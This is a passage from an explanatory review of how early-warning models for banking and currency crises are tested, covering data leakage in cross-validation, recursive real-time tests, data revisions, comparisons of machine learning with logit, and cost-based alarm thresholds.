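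In cross-validation, nearest neighbours caught 89 of 93 pre-crisis quarters, with only 11 false alarms in 1,059 calm ones. Results that good are implausible for financial crises. The most flexible methods also ranked highest, which is the pattern leakage would produce. Holopainen and Sarlin themselves warn that standard cross-validation ignores the correlation between folds, so flexible methods are more likely to appear to fit too well. They think the recursive test deals with the problem.

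The recursive test solves part of the problem. It never trains on later quarters, but in its main version, as in the forecasts of Fuertes and Kalotychou, the training data included outcomes that nobody could have known at the time. In the training data for 2006, for example, 2005 was already labelled a pre-crisis year in much of Europe. When Holopainen and Sarlin removed the quarters whose outcome was still unknown, mean usefulness fell from 0.46 to 0.32. They also had to drop one indicator, household loans relative to income, because too little data remained, so these early labels may not account for the whole fall.

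This change cut logit's score from 0.48 to 0.12, but that of nearest neighbours only from 0.78 to 0.75. Premature labels therefore cannot be the main reason for the high recursive score of nearest neighbours. When a whole crisis was held back, the date model's score fell to zero, so the real model must have been using more than the identity of the quarter.

Holopainen and Sarlin chose the model settings, including k = 2 for nearest neighbours and the size of the neural network, by ten-fold cross-validation on the full sample, and then used the same settings in the recursive test. A forecaster in 2005 could not have done this, because the full sample includes the crises of 2007 and 2008. Leakage also affects which settings are chosen. When the closest neighbours are near-copies from the same crisis, using only two of them gives the best results, but a model that had to recognise an unfamiliar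 crisis might do better by averaging over 20. The published results don't show how much this tuning improved the recursive scores.

Holopainen and Sarlin say they chose the models' settings by cross-validation because tuning them directly on the recursive test could have overfitted the models to it. They argue that if those settings also work recursively, the models are not overfitted. This would be more convincing if the two tests used different crises. The cross-validation covered data back to 1976 but contained only 93 pre-crisis quarters, which would fill fewer than 12 complete windows. The recursive test started in 2005 and contained 91 pre-crisis quarters. The samples differ somewhat because the recursive test lagged the indicators to allow for publication delays, but nearly all the usable pre-crisis quarters seem to have come from the run-up to the same global crisis.

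The last column of the table comes from a stricter version of the recursive test. For each quarter, Holopainen and Sarlin built 500 artificial training sets by drawing countries at random with replacement and then drawing blocks of consecutive quarters. With 15 countries, any one of them is missing from about 36 percent of these samples, and its predictions then depend entirely on other countries' histories. Nearest neighbours fell to 0.37 and the support vector machine to 0.12. Resampling also leaves fewer distinct observations to learn from, which hurts every method, so the fall doesn't directly measure leakage. But machine learning's large lead over logit disappeared. All the other methods were significantly better than the signal method, but there were no other significant differences between individual methods.

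The resampled test also gave a much better idea of the uncertainty. When Holopainen and Sarlin repeated the cross-validation 500 times with different random folds, the standard error for nearest neighbours was 0.016. In the resampled recursive test it was 0.13, about eight times as large. Reshuffling the same quarters among the folds measures only how much the score depends on the shuffle, not how different it would have been with other crises.

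The combined model performed best on resampled data, scoring 0.64 with a standard error of 0.05. The methods made different mistakes, and averaging cancelled some of them. Economists who average the methods also don't have to choose one based on scores inflated by leakage.

Single indicators look nearly useless in the main table partly because of the preference parameter, μ. The signal method used the debt service ratio, which had the best cross-validated score of the 14 indicators. With μ = 0.8, however, six of the 14 produced no alarms at all. Holopainen and Sarlin repeated the exercise with μ = 0.9193, which corresponds to 0.5 under the rate-based loss. Stock price growth then scored 0.55, the gap between credit relative to GDP and its trend scored 0.49, and the debt service ratio scored 0.36.

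### Leaving out whole crises, countries or periods

The obvious fix is to keep related quarters together by assigning each crisis, along with the calm quarters around it, to a single fold. A model then can't pass the test just because its training data included other quarters from the same crisis. A stricter test leaves out entire countries, which also removes their lasting national characteristics from the training data.

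The date model shows where cross-validation falls short. In Beutel and colleagues' data, all eight countries that had a crisis in 2007–09 were in their warning windows at the same time, in the first half of 2006. Suppose the economist leaves out Spain, one of the eight, and uses the date model to estimate its crisis probability in early 2006. The nearest quarters are those of the 14 other countries at the same date, and seven of the 14 were pre-crisis. The model therefore estimates a probability of 50 percent and correctly issues a warning. It would do the same for each of the eight countries. It would also issue false alarms for the other seven, but this is still a remarkable record for a model that uses only the date.

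The same thing can happen with ordinary financial data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls this indirect leakage, which occurs when the training and test series are different but overlap in time. For example, the German DAX and the American S&P 500 share no data points, but they rise and fall together, especially in crises, so training a model on one gives it much of the information about how the other moved over the same period.

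Some indicators reveal the year even more directly. In *A machine learning approach to rank the determinants of banking crises*, Casabianca, Catalano and colleagues (2022) studied 142 crises in 100 countries and found that the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds and world economic growth contributed most to their forecasts. Both may well affect the risk of a crisis, but each has the same value for every country in a given year, so a flexible model can also use them to identify the year. Casabianca and colleagues prevented this shortcut by testing their model on later years, whereas leaving out one country at a time would not have prevented it.

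To prevent this, the economist has to leave out the same period in every country. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025), a study of economic growth in the euro area, splits the timeline into five consecutive blocks and leaves out one at a time for all countries. For crisis data, she should also discard some quarters on either side of the block. Otherwise a warning window may straddle the boundary, and the model can again use the first half to identify the second. A gap of three years would cover a window that begins 12 quarters before a crisis.

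Each repair reduces the data available for training. Leaving the global financial crisis out of Beutel and colleagues' data removes eight of the 22 crises, so the model has to be trained on the other 14. If the score then falls, the earlier score may have been inflated, the model may have had too little training data, or the global financial crisis may have been unlike the others.

Holding out a block from the middle of the record also leaves later years in the training data. An economist who trains a model partly on 2008 and tests it on the Nordic crises of 1991 learns whether the same pattern holds in both periods, but not whether anyone could have spotted it in 1990. Several recent studies of other subjects have therefore replaced random folds with tests that only predict later years from earlier ones. *Beyond Greenwashing* (2026) does this for international capital flows, and *A study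 on healthcare expenditure in Italian regions via Symbolic Regression* (2026) does it for health spending.

### Keeping tuning separate from scoring

An economist can use cross-validation to choose a model's settings, by trying several values and keeping the one with the best score. She can also use it to estimate how well the finished model will do on new data. If she reports the winning score as that estimate, she makes the same error as someone who tests 15 indicators and reports only the best one.

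Nested cross-validation separates tuning from scoring by running one cross-validation inside another. The economist sets aside an outer test fold. Using only the remaining data, she runs a complete cross-validation to choose the settings, refits the model with them, and picks the threshold. Only then does she score the result on the outer fold. She repeats this for every outer fold. With ten folds at both levels and 20 candidate settings, she fits 2,000 models for tuning and ten more for scoring. The chosen settings may differ between outer folds, which is a sign that the data do not determine them well. In crisis data, the folds at both levels need to keep whole crises or periods together.

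Holopainen and Sarlin did not use nested cross-validation, so they chose each method's settings on the same data they used to score it. Because each method had only a few settings, this probably inflated the scores less than placing neighbouring quarters in different folds did.

In political science the error was more serious. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, demonstrated it with artificial data. They created 2,000 observations, about 5 percent of them with an event, and 90 predictors unrelated to the events, so prediction was impossible. They fitted random forests to 1,500 observations and kept 500 for testing. They measured performance partly by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds. A useless model scores about the share of events in the data,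 here 0.05.

Correct cross-validation gave results close to 0.05. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg then introduced a common mistake. Researchers who study rare events often discard most non-events so that the model trains on a balanced sample. This does no harm if they do it only in the training folds. If they do it before splitting the data, the test folds are balanced too, and a useless model scores about 0.5 because half the test cases are events. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg's results were also far too high when they used a single cross-validation to tune the model and then reported the best model's score on its own training data.

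A widely cited paper on civil war made this last mistake. In 2016 Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a random forest was much better than logistic regression at predicting the outbreak of civil wars, and that it had correctly predicted nine of 20 outbreaks in new data. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg refitted the model to the years 1945 to 1989. It reached 0.43 on the precision-recall measure when scored as in the original paper, on its training data, but only 0.07 on the years 1990 to 2000. Civil wars may have changed after the Cold War, which would explain part of the gap, but a score on the training data is not evidence of forecasting ability.

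According to Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, the nine correct predictions came from published code that drew 737 probabilities at random from the in-sample predictions and attached them to the new observations. The file of new data lacked some of the variables the model needed, so the model could not have produced real forecasts from it. They discovered this only by reading the paper and the code side by side.

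In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) extended the check to other work on civil war. Every paper they examined that claimed a clear advantage for complex machine learning over logistic regression failed to reproduce because of leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old logistic models. None of the errors could be detected by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also counted at least 294 papers affected by leakage across 17 fields. They propose that researchers fill in a standard form, called a model info sheet, to justify in detail why their test data are independent of their training data.

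Civil wars, like financial crises, are rare, last several periods and cluster in time. This similarity does not prove that machine-learning models of financial crises have no advantage over logit, but it makes a large reported advantage a reason to check how the researchers formed the folds.

Nested cross-validation cannot undo choices that researchers made before they split the data. In *Performance Uncertainty and Ranking Significance of Early-Warning Models*, Basu, Perrelli and Xin used 25 indicators to predict sudden stops, which are abrupt falls in the flow of foreign capital into a country. They had selected the 25 from more than 70 based on results from an earlier study of the same countries and years. To keep the test data from influencing the selection, they would have had to repeat it inside every training fold.

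### How much a few crises can tell

Even a flawless cross-validation design gives imprecise results when there are few crises. Suppose an economist has 15 crises, treats them as independent, and leaves out one at a time. If her alarm catches 70 percent of them, the 95 percent margin of error is about 23 percentage points either way. Comparing two methods is no easier, because only the crises that one catches and the other misses help to tell them apart. For the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level, one method would have to catch at least six crises that the other misses, without missing any that the other catches. With 15 crises, that is a lead of 40 percentage points.

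Global waves of crises make the problem worse. Of the 55 crises in advanced economies that Casabianca and colleagues list, 19 began in 2007 or 2008. If the economist spreads these over several folds, the folds share a common shock. If she puts them all in one fold, she is in effect testing on one event there, however many countries the fold contains. Crises in emerging economies also come in waves. Of the 18 sudden stops that Basu and colleagues studied in ten countries between 1990 and 2017, six came in 1997–98 and five in 2008–09.

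Basu and colleagues tried to measure how much the ranking of models depends on the data included. They recomputed the scores of the signal method and of random forests in three separate exercises, dropping whole countries, whole years for all countries, or blocks of years in individual countries. When they trained the models on data up to 2007 and tested them on 2008 to 2017, the signal method was better than random forests at the 1 percent significance level. When they moved the dividing line forward in steps and averaged the results, there was no significant difference. The test period from 2008 contained only six crises, five of them from the same wave. Dropping countries or years shows how sensitive a result is to parts of the existing record, but it cannot show how the models would have ranked after a different global crisis.

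Cryptocurrency markets have an even shorter record. *ASRI* (2026) presents an index of systemic risk for these markets and tests it on four crises, each time setting the threshold using only data from before the crisis. The index flagged all four, on average about 26 days ahead. By the usual exact calculation, four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40 percent. The alarm was also on so often before two of the crises, the collapses of Terra/Luna and of Celsius and Three Arrows Capital, that *ASRI* claims no early-warning skill for them. An alarm that is on 80 percent of the time, regardless of conditions, has a 41 percent chance of catching four out of four independent crises.

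## What happens when a model is tested as if in real time?

In most forms of cross-validation, the training data include years after the ones the model has to predict. A policymaker in 2006 had no such data. Recursive evaluation avoids this problem by moving through past dates one at a time and re-estimating the model at each date with only earlier data. When Beutel and colleagues did this for banking crises, the methods with the best in-sample scores had no predictive value, while a simple logit model held up well. Other economists have since reported the opposite result, partly because of differences in how strictly each group ran the test.

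### The procedure, quarter by quarter

A strict recursive test has six steps:

1. Choose a past date, such as the first quarter of 2006.
2. Keep only the figures that statistical offices had published by then.
3. Drop the recent quarters whose outcome was still unknown.
4. Estimate the model on the remaining data and choose the threshold on the same data.
5. Apply both to the latest readings, and record in which countries the alarm goes off.
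6. Move forward one quarter and repeat. After the last date, compare the alarms with what happened.

The third step removes a lot of data. With a warning window of 5 to 12 quarters, researchers can class a quarter as calm only after 12 more quarters have passed without a crisis. For a forecast made in the first quarter of 2006, Beutel and colleagues could therefore train their models only on data up to the first quarter of 2003. They could use later quarters only for countries where a crisis had since begun, because the outcome was then known. Once Britain's crisis began in the third quarter of 2007, for example, they could add the British quarters from late 2004 to mid-2006 to the training data as pre-crisis quarters.

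Under this exception, the latest three years of training data can contain pre-crisis quarters but no calm ones, because a quarter's outcome is known early if a crisis follows, while calm takes the full three years to confirm. In late 2008, every usable observation from 2006 came from a country that had just had a crisis. A flexible model fitted to such data could treat conditions like those of 2006 as a sure sign of a coming crisis. The rule also depends on economists recognising a crisis as soon as it begins, but they often settle its starting date years later.

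### Five methods and 22 crises

Beutel and colleagues ran their recursive test from the third quarter of 2005 to the end of 2016. It produced about 300 forecasts for their 15 countries, 60 of them for pre-crisis quarters. They compared logit with four machine-learning methods: single decision trees, random forests, nearest neighbours and support vector machines. They chose these methods' settings by cross-validation, using only data from before the test period, and allowed for correlation between neighbouring quarters and between countries.

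With all ten indicators and μ at 0.5, relative usefulness was as follows, with 90 percent confidence bands in brackets:

| Method | In-sample | Out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.511 (0.294 to 0.655) | 0.605 (0.481 to 0.727) |
| Decision tree | 0.674 (0.406 to 0.883) | 0.126 (0.007 to 0.248) |
| Random forest | 0.990 (0.672 to 1.000) | −0.003 (−0.126 to 0.124) |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.955 (0.660 to 1.000) | −0.062 (−0.142 to 0.024) |
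| Support vector machine | 0.930 (0.566 to 1.000) | −0.186 (−0.305 to −0.063) |

The random forest was nearly perfect in-sample, but out-of-sample it was no more useful than never raising the alarm, and the support vector machine was even worse. A model can score near zero by raising alarms at random or by raising none. For example, a model overfitted to the crises of the 1970s to 1990s may raise no alarm in 2006 because conditions then don't look enough like those earlier crises.

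Logit scored higher out-of-sample than in-sample, but the two scores cover different quarters, so the gap does not show that it forecasts better than it fits. The in-sample score also covers the earlier crises, which were apparently harder to separate from calm times. In the test period, logit flagged 45 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters and gave false alarms in 35 of the 241 calm ones.

Beutel and colleagues also tried three smaller sets of indicators. One had credit, house prices and share prices, another had the current account, the exchange rate and the oil price, and the last had four macroeconomic variables such as growth and inflation. The out-of-sample scores were:

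| Method | Credit and asset prices | External | Macroeconomic | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.368 | 0.438 | −0.236 | 0.605 |
| Decision tree | 0.201 | 0.390 | −0.605 | 0.126 |
| Random forest | 0.246 | 0.117 | −0.274 | −0.003 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.247 | 0.293 | −0.087 | −0.062 |
| Support vector machine | 0.243 | 0.060 | −0.082 | −0.186 |

Every machine-learning method did better with the three credit and asset-price indicators than with all ten. Only logit benefited from the other seven. We would expect this from overfitting, because each extra indicator gives a flexible method more ways to tell past episodes apart by their accidental features. With ten indicators, even the nearest neighbours of a new observation may not be very similar to it.

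Logit can also fail. With only the macroeconomic indicators, it scored 0.202 in-sample but −0.236 out-of-sample, so a policymaker would have done better to ignore the model.

The weights in the ten-indicator logit model changed little during the test, even as the global financial crisis entered the training data. The weight on the credit gap was 0.53 on the full data, and its standard deviation across the re-estimations was only 0.03. This suggests that the relationship between credit and crises in the earlier data also held before 2008. The model still had the highest relative usefulness overall when Beutel and colleagues raised μ to 0.6, replaced gaps from trend with growth rates, dropped the 1970s, or used a different list of crises. With growth rates, however, nearest neighbours beat logit on the credit and asset-price set.

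### How good could any model be?

Beutel and colleagues argue that the near-perfect in-sample scores were themselves a sign of overfitting, since even predictions based on the true crisis probabilities would sometimes be wrong.

They support this with a theoretical economy built by Boissay, Collard and Smets, in which credit booms sometimes end in banking crises. The equations of this economy are known, so they could calculate the true crisis probability at every moment. Alarms based on that probability still missed about a third of the crises. A logit model estimated only on the simulated history performed almost as well. If real crises are similar, a method that scores 0.99 in-sample must have fitted a good deal of noise, and no method could improve much on logit.

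The second conclusion is less secure than the first. It rests on a result from a simulated economy with one main cause of crises, and nobody knows how much of a real crisis is predictable. In a real economy, a method that captured interactions between indicators could still beat logit, even with a score far below 1.

An individual alarm may also be due to chance, because the estimated probability is uncertain and may be above the threshold only through estimation error. Beutel and colleagues suggest that policymakers act only when the probability is significantly above the threshold, and investigate further when estimation error could explain the difference. In their recursive test, 139 forecasts gave a clear recommendation under this rule, including 33 correct alarms, five false alarms and six missed pre-crisis quarters, for a relative usefulness of 0.80. But more than half of all forecasts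 gave no clear recommendation, and only 33 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters had a clear warning.

### Why did an earlier test favour machine learning?

In the recursive test by Holopainen and Sarlin, most machine-learning methods beat logit. Beutel and colleagues think this was mainly because of the data. More than 95 percent of the pre-crisis quarters in that study fell within the test period, so the first models had almost no crises to learn from and depended on a few influential observations. In Beutel and colleagues' own data, nearly 60 percent of the pre-crisis quarters were available for the first forecast.

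This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why flexible methods, which usually need more data than simple ones, did best where there were the fewest crises to learn from. They may have done so partly because Holopainen and Sarlin tuned their methods on the full sample, whereas Beutel and colleagues used only data from before the test period.

Beutel and colleagues also question the evidence for random forests in a study by Alessi and Detken, which relied on cross-validation. The study's random forest had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, compared with 0.84 and 0.93 for two logit models. Its lead over the better logit model was only 0.01, and cross-validation tends to favour the more flexible method.

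### Figures that nobody had yet

Beutel and colleagues call their test "quasi real-time" because it used the figures as they stood years later. They calculated the trend in each indicator without using later quarters, except at the start of each country's record, where the method needs some years of data to begin. But statistical offices revise figures for GDP, investment and the current account, sometimes by a lot. A model tested on revised figures may therefore respond to a danger that was not yet visible in the data published at the time.

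*Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* (Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with one annual series. In 2011, forecasters expected a value of 4.5 for 2012, which they lowered to 0.2 during 2012. The first official figure, published in 2013, was −2.3. It was revised to −7.2 in 2014 and to −6.9 in 2015. An economist who downloaded the series in 2015 would see a severe deterioration that forecasters had not expected in early 2012.

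Boonman and colleagues measured how much this matters for currency crises in four Latin American and four Central and Eastern European countries. They fitted their models to 1990–2009 and used them to predict crises in 2011–2014. They made each prediction twice, once with revised data from 2015 and once with early estimates. They tested two single indicators at two thresholds each: the current account relative to GDP, and the change in import cover, which is how long a country's foreign reserves could pay for its imports. They also tested a logit model. There were six crises to catch:

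| Model | Crises caught (revised / early) | False alarms (revised / early) | Relative usefulness at μ = 0.5 (revised / early) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import cover, fewer alarms | 2 / 0 | 9 / 4 | −0.01 / −0.15 |
| Import cover, more alarms | 6 / 4 | 19 / 17 | 0.27 / 0.01 |
| Current account, fewer alarms | 4 / 1 | 7 / 7 | 0.40 / −0.10 |
| Current account, more alarms | 5 / 5 | 18 / 20 | 0.14 / 0.06 |
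| Logit | 5 / 3 | 11 / 2 | 0.36 / 0.41 |

(The usefulness scores in the table follow from the counts, under the rate-based loss. The scores that Boonman and colleagues printed for logit are above the maximum that their own formula allows.)

All four single-indicator thresholds looked better with revised data than with early estimates. The stricter current account threshold scored highest on revised data, but with early estimates it was worse than having no threshold, because it missed three more crises and raised no fewer false alarms.

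With early estimates, the logit model caught two fewer crises but raised nine fewer false alarms. A policymaker would have preferred the results from revised data only if her μ was above about 0.54. Boonman and colleagues suggest that early estimates smooth out extremes, which lowers the crisis probabilities. The early estimates gave less accurate probabilities in countries that had crises and more accurate ones in countries that didn't.

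Their early estimates were mostly forecasts made at the start of each year. The comparison therefore includes forecasting errors as well as later revisions, and probably overstates the effect of revisions alone. But they had no early estimates for government debt, domestic credit or money growth, so the logit model used revised figures for these in both versions. With only six crises, a difference of two could also be due to chance.

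Other studies that Boonman and colleagues cite also found that data revisions affect warning models. Gunther and Moore found in 2003 that a warning model for bank failures in 1996–98 did better with data available in 2000 than with the first published figures. Reagle and Salvatore estimated a model of the Asian crisis on data for 54 emerging economies as published in 1996, and again on the 1999 and 2004 updates. The revisions changed the estimates significantly.

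None of this shows how much Beutel and colleagues' logit score would fall with the figures published at the time. Their indicators include share prices and interest rates, which are rarely revised, but also investment and the current account, which are revised more often and were among the most important variables in the model. Complete records of first-published figures don't exist for many countries, which is one reason few researchers run the strict version of the test.

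### Newer evidence for machine learning

Casabianca and colleagues disagree with Beutel and colleagues about which method forecasts best. Casabianca's team used AdaBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees and gives more weight to the observations that earlier trees misclassified. They fitted separate models for 33 advanced and 67 emerging economies, chose the settings on data up to 2005, and tested the models recursively on 2006 to 2017. AdaBoost did better than logit in both groups, and logit was barely better than chance.

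Casabianca and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference, including that they used annual data, more countries and global indicators, and excluded the years just after a crisis. Beutel and colleagues did not try AdaBoost. But Casabianca and colleagues also tested a random forest, and it too beat logit out-of-sample. When they restricted the data to the 15 countries in Beutel and colleagues' study, AdaBoost still did better.

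The two studies disagree at least as much about logit as about machine learning. One reason may be how they measured credit. Beutel and colleagues compared credit with a slow-moving trend, so a boom lasting many years shows up as a large gap. Casabianca and colleagues used a trend that adapts at the speed of ordinary business cycles, so it rises along with a long boom and leaves only a small gap for logit to detect. Their main model also left out house prices and investment, two of the four most important indicators in the other study. AdaBoost still outperformed logit when they added house prices in an extended version.

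A more serious problem is that the training data may have included outcomes that were unknown at the time of the prediction. Casabianca and colleagues count the three years before a crisis as pre-crisis years. To predict 2007, they estimated the model on data from 1970 to 2006. They explain that the model caught many crises in 2006 and 2007 because it could use information on 2005. But in 2006 nobody could have known that 2005 was a pre-crisis year in a country whose crisis began in 2008.

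AdaBoost could exploit such labels more easily than logit. Its two global indicators, the US interest rate and world growth, are fairly similar from one year to the next. If the training data mark 2005 as a pre-crisis year in many countries, a flexible method can issue warnings for 2006 simply because global conditions changed little. When Holopainen and Sarlin removed the unknown outcomes from their test, the random forest's lead over logit shrank from 0.15 to 0.03.

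The test also had few crises to predict, with 36 pre-crisis observations for advanced economies and ten for emerging ones. Casabianca and colleagues call a difference significant if the middle halves of the two models' resampled scores do not overlap. This is a weak standard, because two equally good models with independent errors of the same size would differ by that much about a third of the time.

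The strongest evidence for machine learning may come from a much longer record. In *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (2021; earlier version published by the Bank of England in 2020), Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues used annual data on 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016. Removing the world wars, the later years of the Great Depression, the years just after crises and observations with missing data left 49 crises. The models had to identify the two years before each one.

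Bluwstein and colleagues tested the models both by cross-validation and by forecasting later years from earlier ones. The machine-learning methods generally beat logit in both tests, except for single decision trees. The best method averaged hundreds of decision trees with partly random splits. With thresholds set to catch 80 percent of crises, its false-alarm rate was 18 percent, compared with 31 percent for logit. At μ = 0.5, this raises relative usefulness from 0.49 to 0.62. The share of correct alarms would rise from about 18 to 27 percent, so most alarms would still be false, because only 95 of the 1,249 observations were pre-crisis years.

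Two of the most important indicators were global: average credit growth and the average difference between long-term and short-term interest rates, both calculated across all other countries. With 17 countries, these averages are nearly the same for every country in a given year, so in cross-validation a model could use them to identify the year, just as it can use the US interest rate. The methods still did better in forecasting, where this shortcut is not available, so the forecasting result is more important.

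These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Beutel and colleagues, who acknowledge that machine learning may do better on larger datasets. Bluwstein and colleagues studied more than twice as many crises, spread over a much longer period. A flexible method has a better chance of separating real patterns from coincidences in such data, if crises before 1914 resemble recent ones closely enough.

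Other research also favours more flexible methods. Fouliard, Howell and Rey combined several models, including regressions and decision trees, to forecast crises in seven countries between 1985 and 2018, according to Bluwstein and colleagues. Casabianca and colleagues report that Hellwig found in 2021 that machine learning was significantly more accurate than widely used econometric methods at predicting fiscal crises, in which a government's finances come under severe strain. The same methods may not work for banking crises, which have different causes.

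Huynh and Uebelmesser (2022), in *Early warning models for systemic banking crises*, consider the dispute undecided. They point out that researchers use different lists of crises, indicators and tests, and treat the years after a crisis differently. Their study of 32 advanced economies used only logit models and found that adding political indicators, such as the ideology of the ruling party, improved predictions by a small but statistically significant amount. A fair comparison of methods would have to use the same crises, indicators and test dates for each method, and exclude every outcome that was unknown at the time.

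### A test on one global crisis

Even a strict recursive test can only use the crises that happened during the test period. In Beutel and colleagues' data, 52 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters came from the 2007–09 wave of crises, and the other eight came from Italy's 2011 crisis.

Such a test reveals little about differences between countries, because a rule that uses no economic data does nearly as well as logit. The rule sounds the alarm in all 15 countries from the third quarter of 2005 to the end of 2007, and never again. It catches 52 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters and gives about 70 false alarms in 241 calm quarters, for a relative usefulness of about 0.57, compared with 0.605 for logit.

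Nobody could have known in 2005 when to switch this alarm on and off, whereas the logit model produced its warnings from earlier data. The logit model also raised only about half as many false alarms as the calendar rule, which suggests that it distinguished between countries to some extent. But most of its score could come from detecting a period that was dangerous for rich countries as a whole. The confidence band of 0.481 to 0.727 doesn't measure how well the model would have done in a different global crisis.

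Beutel and colleagues did train and test on different sets of crises. Logit scored 0.692 when they estimated it once on data up to mid-2005 and tested it on the later years, but only 0.273 when they swapped the two periods. The second test was much harder because the model had to predict 83 percent of the data from the other 17 percent. Still, a model fitted almost entirely to the global financial crisis predicted the earlier crises poorly.

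Researchers' hindsight is harder to remove. A recursive test controls which data enter the model at each date, but the economists who choose the indicators, transformations and methods already know what happened. Tornell's revised model of the Asian crisis had the same weakness.

Beutel and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing their indicators in advance on economic grounds instead of searching for the best set. But they made these choices in 2018, and they justified including house prices by referring to the global financial crisis. A researcher could have made some of the same choices in 2005, since Borio and Lowe had identified credit as a warning sign in 2002. Others would have been less obvious then. For example, the slow-moving trend they used for credit matches guidance that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, issued in 2010.

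## Can a threshold be set without fitting it to past crises?

In a recursive test, the economist re-estimates crisis probabilities at each date and then fits a new threshold to them. Sarlin and von Schweinitz argue against fitting the threshold. The economist needs data to estimate how likely a crisis is, but the probability at which a policymaker should act depends on how harmful a missed crisis would be compared with a false alarm, and the policymaker can state that in advance.

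### Deriving the cut-off from the costs

Suppose that each missed pre-crisis quarter costs μ, each false alarm costs 1 − μ, and correct decisions cost nothing, as in the frequency-weighted loss. A country has a probability p of being in a pre-crisis quarter. Staying silent has an expected cost of μp, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − μ)(1 − p). The alarm is cheaper when

(1 − μ)(1 − p) < μp, which simplifies to p > 1 − μ.

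With μ = 0.8, the policymaker should therefore raise the alarm whenever the probability is above 20 percent. At 30 percent, the expected loss would be 0.24 from silence and 0.14 from an alarm. At 10 percent, it would be 0.08 from silence and 0.18 from an alarm. At 20 percent, it would be 0.16 from either.

The idea comes from decision theory developed around 1950. Sarlin and von Schweinitz illustrate it with an umbrella, which is worth taking if carrying it is less bother than the expected discomfort of getting wet.

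In the 2017 version of their paper, Sarlin and von Schweinitz prove that the same cut-off minimises the total loss over all quarters. Write λ for the cut-off and g(λ) for how common quarters with that probability are. Raising λ slightly turns off the alarm in those quarters, which changes the loss in proportion to

μλ − (1 − μ)(1 − λ) = λ − (1 − μ),

multiplied by g(λ). The change is negative as long as λ is below 1 − μ and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at 1 − μ. The shape of g, which depends on the indicators and the crises, makes no difference.

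The rate-based loss gives a different cut-off. A missed quarter now costs μ/P, where P is the share of pre-crisis quarters, and a false alarm costs (1 − μ)/(1 − P). The same comparison gives

p > (1 − μ)P / [(1 − μ)P + μ(1 − P)].

At μ = 0.5, the formula's threshold equals P. In Beutel and colleagues' data, 171 of 1,780 quarters were pre-crisis, so the formula gives a threshold of 9.6 percent. They fitted a threshold of 10.9 percent.

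The rate-based cut-off still depends on past crises, because P has to be estimated from them. Without the 64 pre-crisis quarters of the 2007–09 wave, the cut-off would be 6.2 percent instead of 9.6. It rises when crises become more common, since each missed quarter is then a smaller share of all pre-crisis quarters. Sarlin and von Schweinitz prefer the frequency-weighted loss because they think only the policymaker's preferences should affect the threshold.

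### Putting the preferences into the estimation

Sarlin and von Schweinitz also propose a weighted logit, which takes account of the costs while estimating the model. An ordinary logit gives every quarter the same weight. The weighted version gives each pre-crisis quarter a weight of μ and each calm quarter a weight of 1 − μ, so at μ = 0.8 a pre-crisis quarter counts four times as much as a calm one. For similar quarters with a true crisis probability of p, the fitted value becomes

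μp / [μp + (1 − μ)(1 − p)].

This equals 0.5 when p = 1 − μ, so the policymaker can always use a cut-off of 50 percent.

If the logit describes the data correctly, both methods give the same alarms in large samples. If it doesn't, they can differ, because the weights change which quarters the model fits best. The weights can also reflect the size of each economy, so that a missed crisis in a large country counts for more. But the fitted values are no longer ordinary probabilities, and a policymaker with a different μ has to re-estimate the model, which will change the coefficients as well as the alarms.

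### How far fitted thresholds drift

The fitted threshold described earlier, which ranged from 13 to 28 percent between 2005 and 2009, came from a model by Lo Duca and Peltonen. The policymaker's μ was 0.8 throughout, so the preset cut-off would have stayed at 20 percent. By the formula, a cut-off of 13 percent suits someone who would accept nearly seven false alarms to avoid one missed quarter, and 28 percent suits someone who would accept fewer than three. Refitting the threshold therefore had the same effect as changing the policymaker's preferences.

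Some drift could be justified if crises come in waves. But Sarlin and von Schweinitz found no systematic link between the frequency of crises and the thresholds for four values of μ, so they attribute most of the drift to noise. Thresholds drifted less in Berg and Pattillo's model of currency crises, where the pre-crisis months were spread more evenly over time. In that model, however, the fitted thresholds for rate-based preferences of 0.5 and 0.7 were nearly the same, whereas the formula would put them at 20 and about 10 percent if a fifth of the months were pre-crisis.

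In simulations, the drift disappears slowly as the sample grows. If missed events and false alarms are weighted equally, the correct threshold is 0.5. When events were random, with a 50 percent chance of occurring, the fitted threshold was 0.43 with 100 observations, 0.47 with 1,000 and 0.50 with 10,000. When one of three variables did predict the events, the average fitted threshold approached 1 − μ as the sample grew, but considerable uncertainty remained even in large samples.

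### Do preset thresholds give better warnings?

In the simulations with a useful variable, the preset threshold and the weighted model had higher out-of-sample usefulness on average than the fitted threshold. But they beat it in only slightly more than half of the samples, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Sarlin and von Schweinitz explain that chance moves the fitted threshold in a direction that suits the test data about half the time. When chance moves it the other way, it loses more usefulness than it gains from a favorable move.

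The differences are small because a wrong decision adds only the distance between p and 1 − μ to the expected loss, and near the cut-off that distance is small. If the true probability is 17 percent and the cut-off should be 20 percent, the expected loss from a needless alarm is only 0.03 higher than from silence. In the simulated economy, a policymaker with μ = 0.8 who knew the true probabilities would have a relative usefulness of 0.48 with a cut-off of 20 percent, and 0.45 with a cut-off of either 13 or 28 percent. Drift as large as in the real data would therefore reduce her accuracy only slightly.

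For the test on real data, Sarlin and von Schweinitz used Lo Duca and Peltonen's 14 indicators for 28 countries. A country was in crisis when an index of financial stress was in the top tenth of its own record, and the warning window was the six quarters before. They re-estimated the models each quarter from the second quarter of 2005 to the second quarter of 2009. Relative usefulness, with the frequency-weighted loss, was as follows:

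| | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.95 |
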